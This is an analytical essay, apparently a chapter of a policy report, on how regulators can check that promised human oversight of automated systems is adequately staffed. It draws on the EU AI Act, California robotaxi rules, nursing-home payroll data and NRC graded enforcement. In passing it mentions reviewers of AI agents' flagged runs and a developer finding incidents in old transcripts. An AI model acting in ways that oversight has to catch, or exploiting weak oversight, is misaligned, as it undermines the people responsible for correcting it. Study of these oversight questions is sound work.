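Defenders of the AI Act can reply that human oversight is only one of its safeguards. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a system that it has reason to think presents a serious risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to Mondaq, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so a developer cannot escape the rules by adding a reviewer.

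Imperfect overseers still catch some faults. Suppose a system makes 10 faulty decisions in every 1,000 and its overseer catches seven. If the organisation would have used the system anyway, the oversight duty prevents seven faults. But if officials doing the work themselves would have made only two faulty decisions, and the organisation adopted the system because an overseer made it seem safe, the duty does harm by leaving the public with three faults instead of two. Green's objection is therefore strongest when an organisation adopts a system because of the promise of oversight. It is weaker against California's rules, because the robotaxis were already on the road and a stranded car is hard to overlook.

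Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence, open to public review, that the proposed oversight works. For most systems, that evidence would have to include the overseers' miss rate under a realistic workload. A deployer could estimate that rate with seeded tests, but neither Article 26 nor SB 1246 requires this.

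## How can a regulator check that the promised staff exist and can do the job?

The simplest check is to ask the organisation how many overseers it has. Even an honest answer may be much higher than the number of people who could respond to a request.

### From 20 names to 12 overseers

Suppose a deployer tells its regulator that 20 overseers cover the Saturday evening shift, and the roster lists 20 names. Two called in sick. Two of the other 18 spent the evening on a training course and never logged in to the request desk. Another two logged in but were not certified for the kind of request the system was sending. Of the remaining 14, one was on a break at any given time and another was on the phone to the police about a crash, which left 12 to handle requests.

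If the system sends 120 requests an hour and each takes five minutes, the offered load is ten. The last column of the table gives the average wait for each count, calculated with the Erlang C formula.

| Who counts as an overseer | Number | Where a regulator could find it | Average wait with this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the roster | 20 | Roster | Under 1 second |
| Those who came to work | 18 | Payroll | Under 1 second |
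| Those who logged in | 16 | Login records | 3 seconds |
| Those with the right certificate | 14 | Certification records | 13 seconds |
| Those free of other duties | 12 | The desk's log of who is available | 67 seconds |

In this example, one request in five would wait more than two minutes, and the queue would grow without limit if requests rose by a fifth. A regulator who relied on the roster would expect almost no waiting. Penalties for false statements would not help, because nobody has lied, so the regulator has to specify which of the five numbers it wants.

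Driverless-vehicle companies already collect much of the information needed to work out the lowest number of qualified people available at any time. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that assistants leave the pool that receives requests as soon as they log out, and its software checks an assistant's certificates before assigning a request. Aurora links every recorded session to one assistant's user ID. A regulator with access to such logs could probably reconstruct how many qualified people were available in any minute of the year.

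### Ranking the evidence

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence of working oversight to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can prove | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | What the organisation intends | Staff may not follow it |
| Roster | Whom a manager planned to have on shift | People fail to turn up, or a manager adds names for an inspection |
| Payroll | Whom the organisation paid, and for how long | Paid staff may be doing other work |
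| Login records | Who was connected, and when | Someone leaves a session open or shares an account |
| Response times | How long requests waited | Overseers rush, or the clock starts late |
| Unannounced visit | Who is there and what they are doing | Somebody tips off the site, or inspectors come only in office hours |
| Drill | Whether the team can handle a surge | The organisation calls in extra staff beforehand |
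| Seeded test | Whether overseers notice known faults | Overseers learn to recognise the planted faults |

A regulator can't rely only on seeded tests, which plant faults for overseers to catch. Three excellent overseers might catch every planted fault they see while hundreds of other cases wait unopened. The regulator could detect that shortage of staff by checking login records and response times.

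Average response times can easily mislead even when every record is accurate. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help themselves before an assistant answers. Suppose that 80 of every 100 requests end this way after five seconds, and the other 20 wait a minute for a person. The average wait is 16 seconds, although a car that needs a person waits 60. A regulator should ask for separate waiting times for the requests that a person answers.

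Unannounced visits are harder to manipulate, but they cover very few hours. If a desk is short of people in 10% of its hours, a visit at a random time has a one in ten chance of finding the problem. A regulator would need 22 such visits to have a 90% chance of finding it at least once. Inspectors who came only on weekdays could miss a weekend shortage for years.

Visits are more useful for checking other records. An inspector can compare the names logged in with the people at the desks, and if they match on several surprise visits, the regulator can put more trust in the login records for other hours. A US regulator would find this difficult at Waymo's centres in the Philippines.

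Ordinary records may not include a real surge, but a drill can simulate one by replaying past requests to the desk, with no vehicles waiting for the answers. The regulator should choose the time, because a company that knows the date can put its best people on shift. Overseers busy with a drill cannot help real vehicles, so the drill needs either extra staff to handle real requests or a quiet hour, though a drill in a quiet hour may make the team look better than it is.

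### Payroll records in US nursing homes

US nursing homes show what can happen when a regulator replaces self-reports with records. Like AI oversight, nursing home care depends on enough qualified people being there at all hours, and inspectors see only a few of those hours.

US nursing homes used to report their own staffing for a short period around their annual inspection, and officials rarely audited the figures. Since 2016, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, has collected daily staffing figures linked to payroll. According to *Staffing Patterns in US Nursing Homes During COVID-19 Outbreaks*, each home submits an identifier for every employee, the person's job, whether they are on salary or contract, and the hours they worked. Researchers can use the identifiers to follow individual workers over time.

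Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski analysed a year of these records from more than 15,000 homes. Self-reported staffing was higher than the payroll figure 70% of the time, according to Kacik's *Nursing Home Staffing Levels Often Fall Below CMS Expectations* (2019). Inflated reports may explain some of the gap, but Grabowski also says in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) that staffing rose around inspections and returned to normal afterwards. A home could therefore have reported its staffing accurately for those weeks and still misled CMS about the rest of the year.

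The records also showed that 54% of homes met the staffing level CMS expected of them on fewer than one day in five. CMS calculates that level for each home from its residents' needs. These homes did not necessarily break the law, because the federal minimum at the time was a registered nurse for eight hours a day and a registered or licensed practical nurse at all times, with no general ratio of staff to residents.

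Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that total staffing fell by about 17% at weekends and registered nurses' time by 38%. Homes averaged 0.66 hours (about 40 minutes) of registered nurses' time per resident per day. These figures imply about 44 minutes on weekdays and 27 or 28 at weekends, a drop of roughly 17 minutes. The 17 minutes that Vanderbilt University Medical Center gives as the weekend level is almost certainly the size of this drop.

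HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the US health department, found a similar pattern when it compared the 2018 records with the legal minimum. Weekends accounted for 65% of the days on which homes reported too little nursing time, so a weekend day was between four and five times as likely as a weekday to fall below the minimum. CMS used the payroll data to calculate the staffing ratings it published for families, but not to enforce the daily requirements.

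In 2018 CMS began giving the lowest staffing rating to any home that reported no registered nurse on at least seven days in a quarter. According to HHS OIG, after CMS announced the policy, 27% fewer homes reported days with no registered nurse, while 7% more reported days with some registered nurse time but less than the required eight hours. HHS OIG considers this an overall improvement, but a home could still escape the penalty by having a nurse in for one hour. If an AI regulator penalised only shifts with no overseer at all, deployers would have a similar reason to keep one person on duty when they needed seven.

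Payroll data have other limits. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* argues that the official turnover measures miss a growing number of short-term workers, so a home may look more stable than it is. The payroll system improved information about hours worked but did not verify the quality of care. In the McKnight's article *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, Grabowski warns that most of the published quality measures, such as the rate of pressure ulcers, still came from the homes themselves and that CMS rarely audited them.

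Even daily payroll totals would be too coarse for an AI request desk. Seven overseers on duty around the clock work 168 hours a day. A desk with eight overseers for 20 hours and two for the other four also totals 168 hours, but two people cannot keep up with an offered load of five. A regulator would need figures for each hour at least. The San Francisco blackout overwhelmed Waymo's assistants within one evening, and a daily total might have looked normal.

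### Senator Markey's questions

The nearest equivalent for AI oversight is Senator Markey's 2026 inquiry, which relied entirely on what companies chose to report. On 3 February he sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He asked about topics including remote assistants' locations, qualifications, shifts and sobriety. He also asked how often vehicles used remote assistance and what share of these sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan.

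All seven replied, but none disclosed the frequency, and their other answers differed widely. The table combines the letters with figures that some companies later gave the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | One-way network delay | Assistants' driving licence | Reason for withholding the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | US | It varies, and operational details are proprietary |
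| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | US | It keeps changing, could mislead and is confidential |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | US, except a few people with disabilities | None stated |
| Nuro | 200 ms | US | Security, privacy and confidentiality |
| Tesla | Not given | US, held for at least three years | Trade secrets |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas | US or Philippine | Trade secrets and harm to its competitive position |
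| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | US | None stated |

The network delays reveal less about staffing than they seem to, because they exclude any wait for a free assistant. Markey had asked how long it takes from a vehicle's request until a human begins to deal with it, but the companies mostly answered with the time a signal takes to travel. Waymo acknowledges the difference and says the full response takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but gives no worst-case figure. In the Saturday shift example, the shortage of overseers added more than a minute to the average wait, compared with the extra tenth of a second for a signal from the Philippines.

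May Mobility reasonably argues that the companies' figures would not be comparable because they may count different things, but a regulator could address this by writing a common definition. In his letter, Markey cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. Markey calls the reason for the discrepancy unclear. The two figures may count different events, since an assistant can advise a car that never leaves autonomous mode.

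The number of requests matters for staffing, and Waymo itself tracks requests by city and time of day to make sure it has enough assistants. Waymo also argues that the number is not material to understanding how well its software drives, because most requests resolve themselves, and it may be right about that. It treats its ratio of assistants to vehicles as confidential, although anyone can calculate the worldwide average from two numbers it has published. A regulator would need to know how the ratio changes by place and hour, which Waymo keeps secret.

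Zoox's letter suggests that the company has similar information. It monitors how busy its assistants are in real time, and it can bring in more staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. A regulator could ask for a record of each time Zoox took one of these steps. Frequent cuts in service could mean the team is too small, though they would also show that the company responds when its staff are overloaded.

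Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, a drop it attributes to better software. A regulator can't work out from these percentages how many assistants Motional needs without also knowing the total number of interactions. That total would have fallen by almost nine-tenths if other kinds of interaction stayed level, but it could also have stayed the same if the other kinds grew more than ninefold.

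In Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, Missy Cummings argues that the companies are silent because the frequency would show the public how limited the vehicles are. She may be right, but nobody can test the claim without the figures. Competitors could also learn something from them, as Waymo fears. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would meet much of that concern, since Waymo objected specifically to sharing the data in a letter that had no legal protection against publication.

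As a single senator, Markey could not legally compel the companies to answer his letter. His office has asked NHTSA to investigate and plans a bill with reporting requirements (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In California, SB 1246 will require records of technicians' response times, but a technician's quick arrival at a stranded car is not evidence that the remote desk had enough staff.

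### Reports on content moderators

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish information about their content moderation staff every six months. Content moderators decide whether posts break the law or the platform's rules, often after software has flagged the posts, so their work resembles that of many AI overseers.

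The platforms must report the number of people who moderate content for each official EU language, along with their qualifications, language skills, training and support. The breakdown by language is useful because a platform with thousands of moderators may have only two who can read Estonian.

Suppose a platform reports 40 moderators for Finnish. If it takes 5.25 people to keep one position filled around the clock, they could cover seven or eight positions, or fewer if some of them also moderate Swedish. The platform would not need to report how many moderators are on duty on a Sunday night or how many posts each one reviews in an hour. Forty people might be enough to review 2,000 posts a day but far too few for 200,000.

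The law also requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools, by language, but it has no equivalent requirement for human moderators. A regulator that adapted this scheme to AI oversight would do well to require reports of overseers' hours on duty, workload and miss rates on seeded tests. Without these figures, the regulator would learn that the staff exist but little about whether they can do the job.

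### Checklists and performance tests

An inspector can check whether oversight works by going through a checklist or by testing the overseers. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) discuss this choice for the EU AI Act in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Their examples of checklist items include whether the system has a stop button, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether the overseer has been told about the tendency to trust AI output too much.

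Such questions are easy to answer, and an inspector can settle some of them conclusively, since a system without any means of stopping it clearly has a problem. But an organisation could satisfy the last item, and the Article 14 duty behind it, with a general warning. Adding items would not necessarily help. Langer and colleagues point out that a checklist could go into endless detail about an overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, and someone would still have to decide which details matter.

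Sharma, a consultant who has assessed about a dozen organisations, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams often present an organisation chart as proof of oversight. He would instead ask for the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what should prompt them to intervene, whom they should alert, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A dozen clients are not a representative sample, and Sharma sells this kind of help. Even so, an inspector who has the reviewer's name can ask that person whether they have ever stopped the system.

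Sharma also points to the logs that deployers of high-risk systems must keep for at least six months under Article 26, where the logs are under their control. If the logs record when a reviewer opened and approved each case, an inspector could calculate how long it was open before approval. A median of three seconds for a 20-page application would be strong evidence against the deployer, but a median of ten minutes would be much weaker evidence in its favour, because a page can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

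A performance test measures oversight more directly. Overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers count how many faulty outputs the overseers detect and correctly override. Langer and colleagues see this as the way to show that oversight is effective, but warn that it requires specialist staff and careful design. A result from a hospital may not apply to a recruitment office, and a new version of the software or a change of staff may make the result obsolete.

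A deployer can prepare for an announced test, just as it can for an announced inspection. Planting faults in the overseers' ordinary work largely avoids this problem. A regulator would still have to choose the faults, or at least check them, because a deployer that sets its own test can make it easy.

Langer and colleagues add that vague standards can discourage small businesses from using AI, because they have no compliance department to interpret the rules. Requiring every deployer to run an experiment would burden small businesses even more, which is a good argument for keeping checklists as the routine method.

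Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but it could miss the most worrying organisations. A deployer with perfect documents and exhausted overseers would clearly pass the checklist, so it would never be tested. The regulator could therefore also test a random sample of deployers every year, including some with perfect checklists. If it tested 5% of them each year, a given deployer would have about a 40% chance of being tested at least once in ten years. That is a modest threat to any single company, but the regulator would learn from the sample whether passing the checklist is related to catching faults.

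### What an outside audit covers

Companies can also hire an auditor. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and spent several days at one of its centres watching training and daily work. According to Waymo's letter, the audit confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best-practice guide. The audit is better evidence than a written policy because outsiders saw people doing the job.

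A company could follow the guide in every respect and still have too few assistants at busy times, which limits what such an audit can establish. An industry consortium wrote the guide, and Aurora says it led the work to define remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey complains that the guide contains little about matters such as where assistants work, how many vehicles each one supports and what happens when they cannot reach a vehicle. Waymo's summary of the audit mentions training, safety processes and cybersecurity, but not the number of assistants on duty, waiting times or performance in a surge.

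Outside evaluators who work inside an AI developer could run into the same limit. They might have full access to a new model but never see the rota of the people who review its agents' flagged runs. To check staffing, they would need permission to see the review queue at any hour, compare it with the login records and plant their own test cases. Their access agreement would have to grant that permission, because a developer that is short of reviewers has little reason to volunteer the information.

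## What happens when an organisation's oversight gets worse?

A regulator that can only close an organisation down will rarely act on a moderate decline, because closure is too drastic. Under graded enforcement, the regulator starts with enhanced inspection, adds restrictions if the problem is serious or persists, and removes them once the organisation has recovered. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most detailed scheme, which does not concern AI. California adopted a looser version for driverless vehicles in April 2026.

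### The five columns for US reactors

The NRC places every operating reactor in one of five columns of a chart called the Action Matrix. It chooses the column using inspectors' findings and performance indicators, which are figures the plant submits every quarter. It rates each result Green, White (low to moderate safety significance), Yellow or Red, in order of increasing seriousness. The table is based on the manual that the NRC issued on 14 May 2026.

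| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the plant identified itself | Routine inspection |
| 2 | Any other White result | Inspection 95001, on the plant's explanation of the problem |
| 3 | One Yellow result | Inspection 95002, which also looks for the problem elsewhere in the plant |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | Inspection 95003, a broad review that includes safety culture; written commitments; a meeting with the commissioners |
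| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the plant can or will protect the public | Shutdown order |

In Column 2, the plant's staff work out what went wrong, and inspectors check that their corrections are prompt and effective. In Column 3, NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021) instructs inspectors to assess for themselves how far the problem and its causes extend, rather than rely on the plant's account. If an AI deployer's night team missed faults because its shifts were too long, the equivalent would be to check whether the day team, or a team at another site, worked the same shifts.

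In Column 4, inspectors also ask whether the NRC itself responded properly to the earlier decline. AI regulators would benefit from doing the same, since their first thresholds will probably be wrong.

A plant leaves Column 2 or 3 by passing the extra inspection. A finding used to count against a plant for at least four quarters, until NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice 23-012* (2023) ended that rule. A plant can now return quickly if it fixes its problem quickly, but otherwise it can stay in the column for years. Under the October 2024 manual, a finding still counts during an appeal.

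Leaving Column 4 is harder. The NRC records what the plant has promised to do, and the plant stays in Column 4 until inspectors confirm that it has met the conditions for leaving, even if every original finding has closed. For up to two years afterwards, the NRC can add as much as 200 hours of inspection because, according to the manual, real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters.

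The May 2026 manual also changed what moves a plant to a higher column. Under the previous version, three White results at once in the same area put a plant in Column 3. The new criteria for Column 3 list only a Yellow result, so a plant could apparently have several White results and stay in Column 2. This would matter for staffing, because a shortage of people seems more likely to cause many moderate problems than a single serious one.

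### When crews fail their tests

The NRC has a separate method for rating problems with the requalification of reactor operators. Its *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* covers examination results as well as the operators' performance. A plant whose crews do badly in tests can therefore face closer inspection before anyone makes a mistake with the reactor.

In *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process (SDP)* (2011), the NRC reasons that operators' examination results indicate how they will perform in the plant, much as an equipment test indicates whether the equipment will work when needed. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) leaves actual operator errors to a different method. The NRC reissued its rating method for requalification on 30 April 2026, according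 to its *Inspection Manual Table of Contents* (2026), so details in the older documents may be out of date.

Test results matter a lot because inspectors see very little ordinary work. NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024) budgets 16 hours a year at each site for four observations in the control room. That is less than 0.2% of the hours in a year, although the NRC's two resident inspectors at each plant also see work outside these formal observations. An examination can still overstate how alert a crew is on a quiet night. Seeded tests partly avoid this problem.

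### Fewer routine inspections

Graded enforcement depends on someone noticing the decline, and the NRC is cutting back the inspections that would reveal it. In March 2026 its commissioners approved changes that, together with earlier and proposed ones, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* argues that reactors have performed better since the scheme began in 2000 and that some inspections took many hours but found little. The staff's proposals covered routine inspections and the rules for recording findings, not the extra inspections in Columns 2 to 4.

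The 2025 results seem to support the NRC. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of the 95 reactors in the top category and five in the second. But the ratings come partly from inspections, so they can't show how many problems inspectors missed. An NRC staff member told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants themselves had missed (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). Former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane pointed to Japan's Fukushima accident, which followed years of self-inspections that overlooked safety problems.

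The commissioners asked for a review of the cuts' combined effects and allowed staff to readjust the programme if safety performance declines significantly (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). But fewer inspections also make a decline harder to see. The rules may change again soon, since the NRC has proposed a wider overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

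The main lesson for an AI regulator is to build a record of inspection results before reducing inspections. The NRC had 25 years of results before it cut its routine inspections. A regulator that started with light inspection would have no earlier record for comparison, and might take a lack of findings as evidence that overseers were doing well.

### California's restrictions on driverless vehicles

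Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a driverless-vehicle company's permit, and it seldom did. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai, that the DMV had acted against by June 2026.

Cruise, a General Motors company, ran robotaxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 its cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. California's DMV had no power to reduce the fleet, so it negotiated a voluntary cut of 50%. The California Senate Committee on Transportation gives the original limit as 300 cars, so the cut would leave 150.

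On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits that month, after claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver.

Neither legislative account blames Cruise's problems on a shortage of remote staff. Halving the fleet would still have eased any such shortage, because each assistant would have had half as many cars if Cruise had kept the same team. But there is no sign that anyone worked out how large the cut should be.

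The Pony.ai case is closer to a penalty for poor oversight staffing. The DMV took away the company's permit after a crash in October 2021 and later suspended it again. The California State Assembly paper's wording of the second reason is garbled, "for allowing drivers to test safety violations", but it probably means that Pony.ai used test drivers with violations on their records. Test drivers are overseers because they sit in the car to take over from the software. If this reading is right, the DMV has acted against a company because of who its overseers were, but never because of how many it had. Waymo is not on the list, despite the San Francisco blackout.

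The DMV now has the intermediate powers it lacked in 2023. It can limit a company's fleet size, the area where its cars drive, their hours, their speed and the weather they drive in. It can also require a person in the car. These measures would affect an overloaded assistance desk very differently:

| Restriction | Likely effect on an overloaded desk |
|---|---|
| Fewer vehicles | Fewer requests at all hours |
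| Shorter hours | No requests when the desk has too few people |
| Smaller area | Large effect if the excluded streets cause most requests |
| Bad-weather ban | Prevents surges caused by storms, but not by power cuts |
| Lower speed | Probably little |
| A person in each car | Help on the spot, but many more staff |

To choose sensibly, the DMV would need to know how many requests the cars send, and when and where they send them. Companies have refused to publish that information, but the DMV may be able to obtain it. According to Inside Global Tech, the DMV can send a company a notice demanding information about risky vehicle behaviour "or other issues", and take action against a company that doesn't reply.

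A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem. The California State Assembly paper mentions no inspection or test that the company must pass first. The DMV could still require evidence, but a company would find it easier to describe a new rota than to show that it works at 6 p.m. on a Friday.

### What California's reports would miss

The DMV used to learn about stranded cars from social media and the news. Companies must now report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. This should help the DMV notice a serious failure.

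The definition leaves out most of the delays that a shortage of assistants would cause. A stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car, or drive it in person or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes in a traffic lane for an assistant's answer and then drives on does not count. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars drove on by themselves after most of their 1,593 long stops, so only about 60 would have been reportable.

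Police can also write a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but they give it to the company, which must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy. The California State Assembly paper points out that this makes it unclear how the DMV would know about a notice the company didn't forward, and that the notice carries no set penalty.

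### Orders and fines in the EU

The EU AI Act relies on orders and fines rather than a fixed series of steps. As adopted in 2024, it lets national authorities obtain a company's documents, evaluate a system that poses a risk, and order the company to correct or withdraw it. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a deployer that breaches Article 26. For small businesses, the lower figure is the limit.

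No authority can fine a deployer for breaking Article 26's staffing duty until the duty takes effect, in December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission has separate powers over developers of general-purpose models, but Measure 8.2 of the voluntary code calls only for "appropriate" resources, so the Commission would have trouble proving that a developer had too few reviewers.

A high maximum fine deters little if a company is unlikely to face it. Suppose a deployer with a turnover of €100 million saves €500,000 a year by leaving ten oversight jobs empty. If it expected the maximum fine of €15 million, filling the jobs would be cheaper once the chance of getting caught exceeded 1 in 30 a year. If it expected a fine of €1 million, that chance would have to exceed 1 in 2. Frequent inspections would therefore probably improve staffing more than a higher maximum fine.

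### An invented lender

This example is illustrative, and no regulator uses these thresholds. A lender uses an AI system to assess 100,000 loan applications a quarter. Overseers check every decision, about 1,000 of which are faulty. The lender also plants 200 faults each quarter. Its overseers normally miss 20 of these, or 10%, but between January and March they miss 50, or 25%.

This is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the new miss rate is about 19% to 31%. If the overseers miss real faults at the same rate, 250 faulty decisions now reach customers each quarter instead of 100. A regulator should track missed faults, because the lender could truthfully report that its overseers still catch 750 faults, only 17% fewer than before.

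| Level | Trigger | Extra checks | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miss rate of 15% or less | None | None |
| 2 | Over 15% in one quarter | Regulator reviews the lender's explanation and shift records | None |
| 3 | Over 20% in one quarter, or over 15% in two running | Regulator plants its own faults, visits unannounced and tests other teams | Fewer applications |
| 4 | Over 40%, or no improvement after two quarters at level 3 | Full review of staffing, training and management | Small loans only |
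| 5 | Falsified results, or failure to improve at level 4 | Review before any restart | Suspension |

The lender goes straight to level 3. The regulator first has to rule out a change in the test, since the lender may have planted harder faults this time. Reusing some of last year's faults would show whether it did. The regulator then compares the misses by hour of shift and by type of fault. If most misses come late in the day, and the shift records show that the lender took on more applications without hiring anyone, the likely cause is overload, and sending everyone on a course would waste time the team doesn't have.

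The lender would have to cut its applications by 60% to bring missed faults back to 100 a quarter at a miss rate of 25%. But if overload caused the decline, overseers should do better with fewer cases. If the regulator halved the number of applications and the miss rate fell to 15%, about 75 real faults would get through each quarter, fewer than the original 100. It would make sense to start with the smaller cut and test again before imposing a larger one.

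To return to level 1, the lender must keep its miss rate at 15% or below for two quarters, without stopping more sound decisions than it used to. Requiring two quarters makes it less likely that a team passes by luck. A team whose true miss rate was still 18% would have about a 16% chance of passing one quarter but only about a 2% chance of passing two in a row. The regulator should then let the number of applications rise in stages, because a team that copes with 50,000 may fail again at 100,000.

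Small deployers would exceed the threshold by chance more often. A team whose true miss rate is 10% has about a 1% chance of exceeding 15% in any given quarter if it is tested with 200 planted faults, and about a 10% chance if it is tested with 40. This is one reason level 2 leads only to questions. A regulator could also combine several quarters of results for a small team, but it would then take longer to notice a real decline.

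Even for the large lender, the scheme is slow. If the lender reported three weeks after the quarter ended, roughly as reactor operators do, the regulator would learn in late April about a decline that began in January. By then, more than 180 additional faulty decisions would have reached customers. Quarterly grading suits a gradual decline but is too slow to help during an emergency such as the San Francisco blackout. For emergencies, California lets local officials declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of the message.

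### Would penalties discourage reporting?

The lender in the example runs its own tests and loses half its business for months after one bad result. Planting faults that are easy to catch would therefore be safer for the lender, though not for its customers. AI developers face a similar temptation to avoid finding problems. Anthropic found some of its incidents only by searching old transcripts, and a company that expected a penalty for every incident it found would have less reason to search.

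The NRC softened its scheme in May 2026 in a way that addresses this problem. According to *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-022* (2026), a White finding that a plant identifies itself no longer moves the plant into Column 2, though the plant must still work out the cause and inspectors still review its work. The exception does not cover Yellow or Red findings. It is too early to know whether plants will report more as a result.

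A faulty decision harms a customer just as much when the lender was the first to notice the problem. A regulator could therefore waive the fine for a company that promptly reports a decline in its oversight, but keep any restriction that protects the public in the meantime. The EU's rules partly allow for this, since when setting a fine, authorities must consider whether the company reported its own breach.

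Regulators should penalise an organisation more for hiding a decline in oversight than for the decline itself. The robotaxi company Cruise kept its permits, with a smaller fleet, after a series of disruptive incidents, and lost them after claims that it had misrepresented a crash. This is weak evidence for the principle, because the crash was also much more serious than the earlier incidents. Still, a company that expects to keep operating after an honest report and to lose its permit after a false one has good reason to report honestly. This works only if the regulator has some chance of detecting a false report, so the regulator should plant some of the test faults itself.

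### Are there enough agreed measures?

The NRC compares 95 reactors that do much the same job. AI deployers do very different jobs, so a miss rate of 10% might be excellent for one and terrible for another. Even within a single industry, regulators have not settled on what to count. In April 2026, the California Senate Committee on Transportation found no clear standard for reporting driverless-vehicle accidents. Later that month, California stopped requiring reports of disengagements, when a test car leaves autonomous mode, and replaced them with reports on immobilisations, hard braking and system failures.

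A regulator can avoid part of this difficulty by comparing each deployer with its own past. A rise from 10% to 25% is cause for concern even if people disagree about whether 10% was acceptable. But a deployer that started at 25% and stayed there would never trigger closer inspection, so the regulator would also need to set a maximum for each type of work. The comparison also becomes unreliable when the AI system changes, because a new version may produce faults that are harder to spot. The deployer would then need a new baseline, and one that updated its system every month might never be able to establish it.

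Waiting times have fewer of these problems, because they can be compared across companies and a software update doesn't change how to measure them. The lack of agreed measures is therefore a better reason to delay penalties for poor review than for slow answers. A regulator could begin with hourly waiting times at request desks, and collect miss rates without penalties for a year or two before setting thresholds for them.
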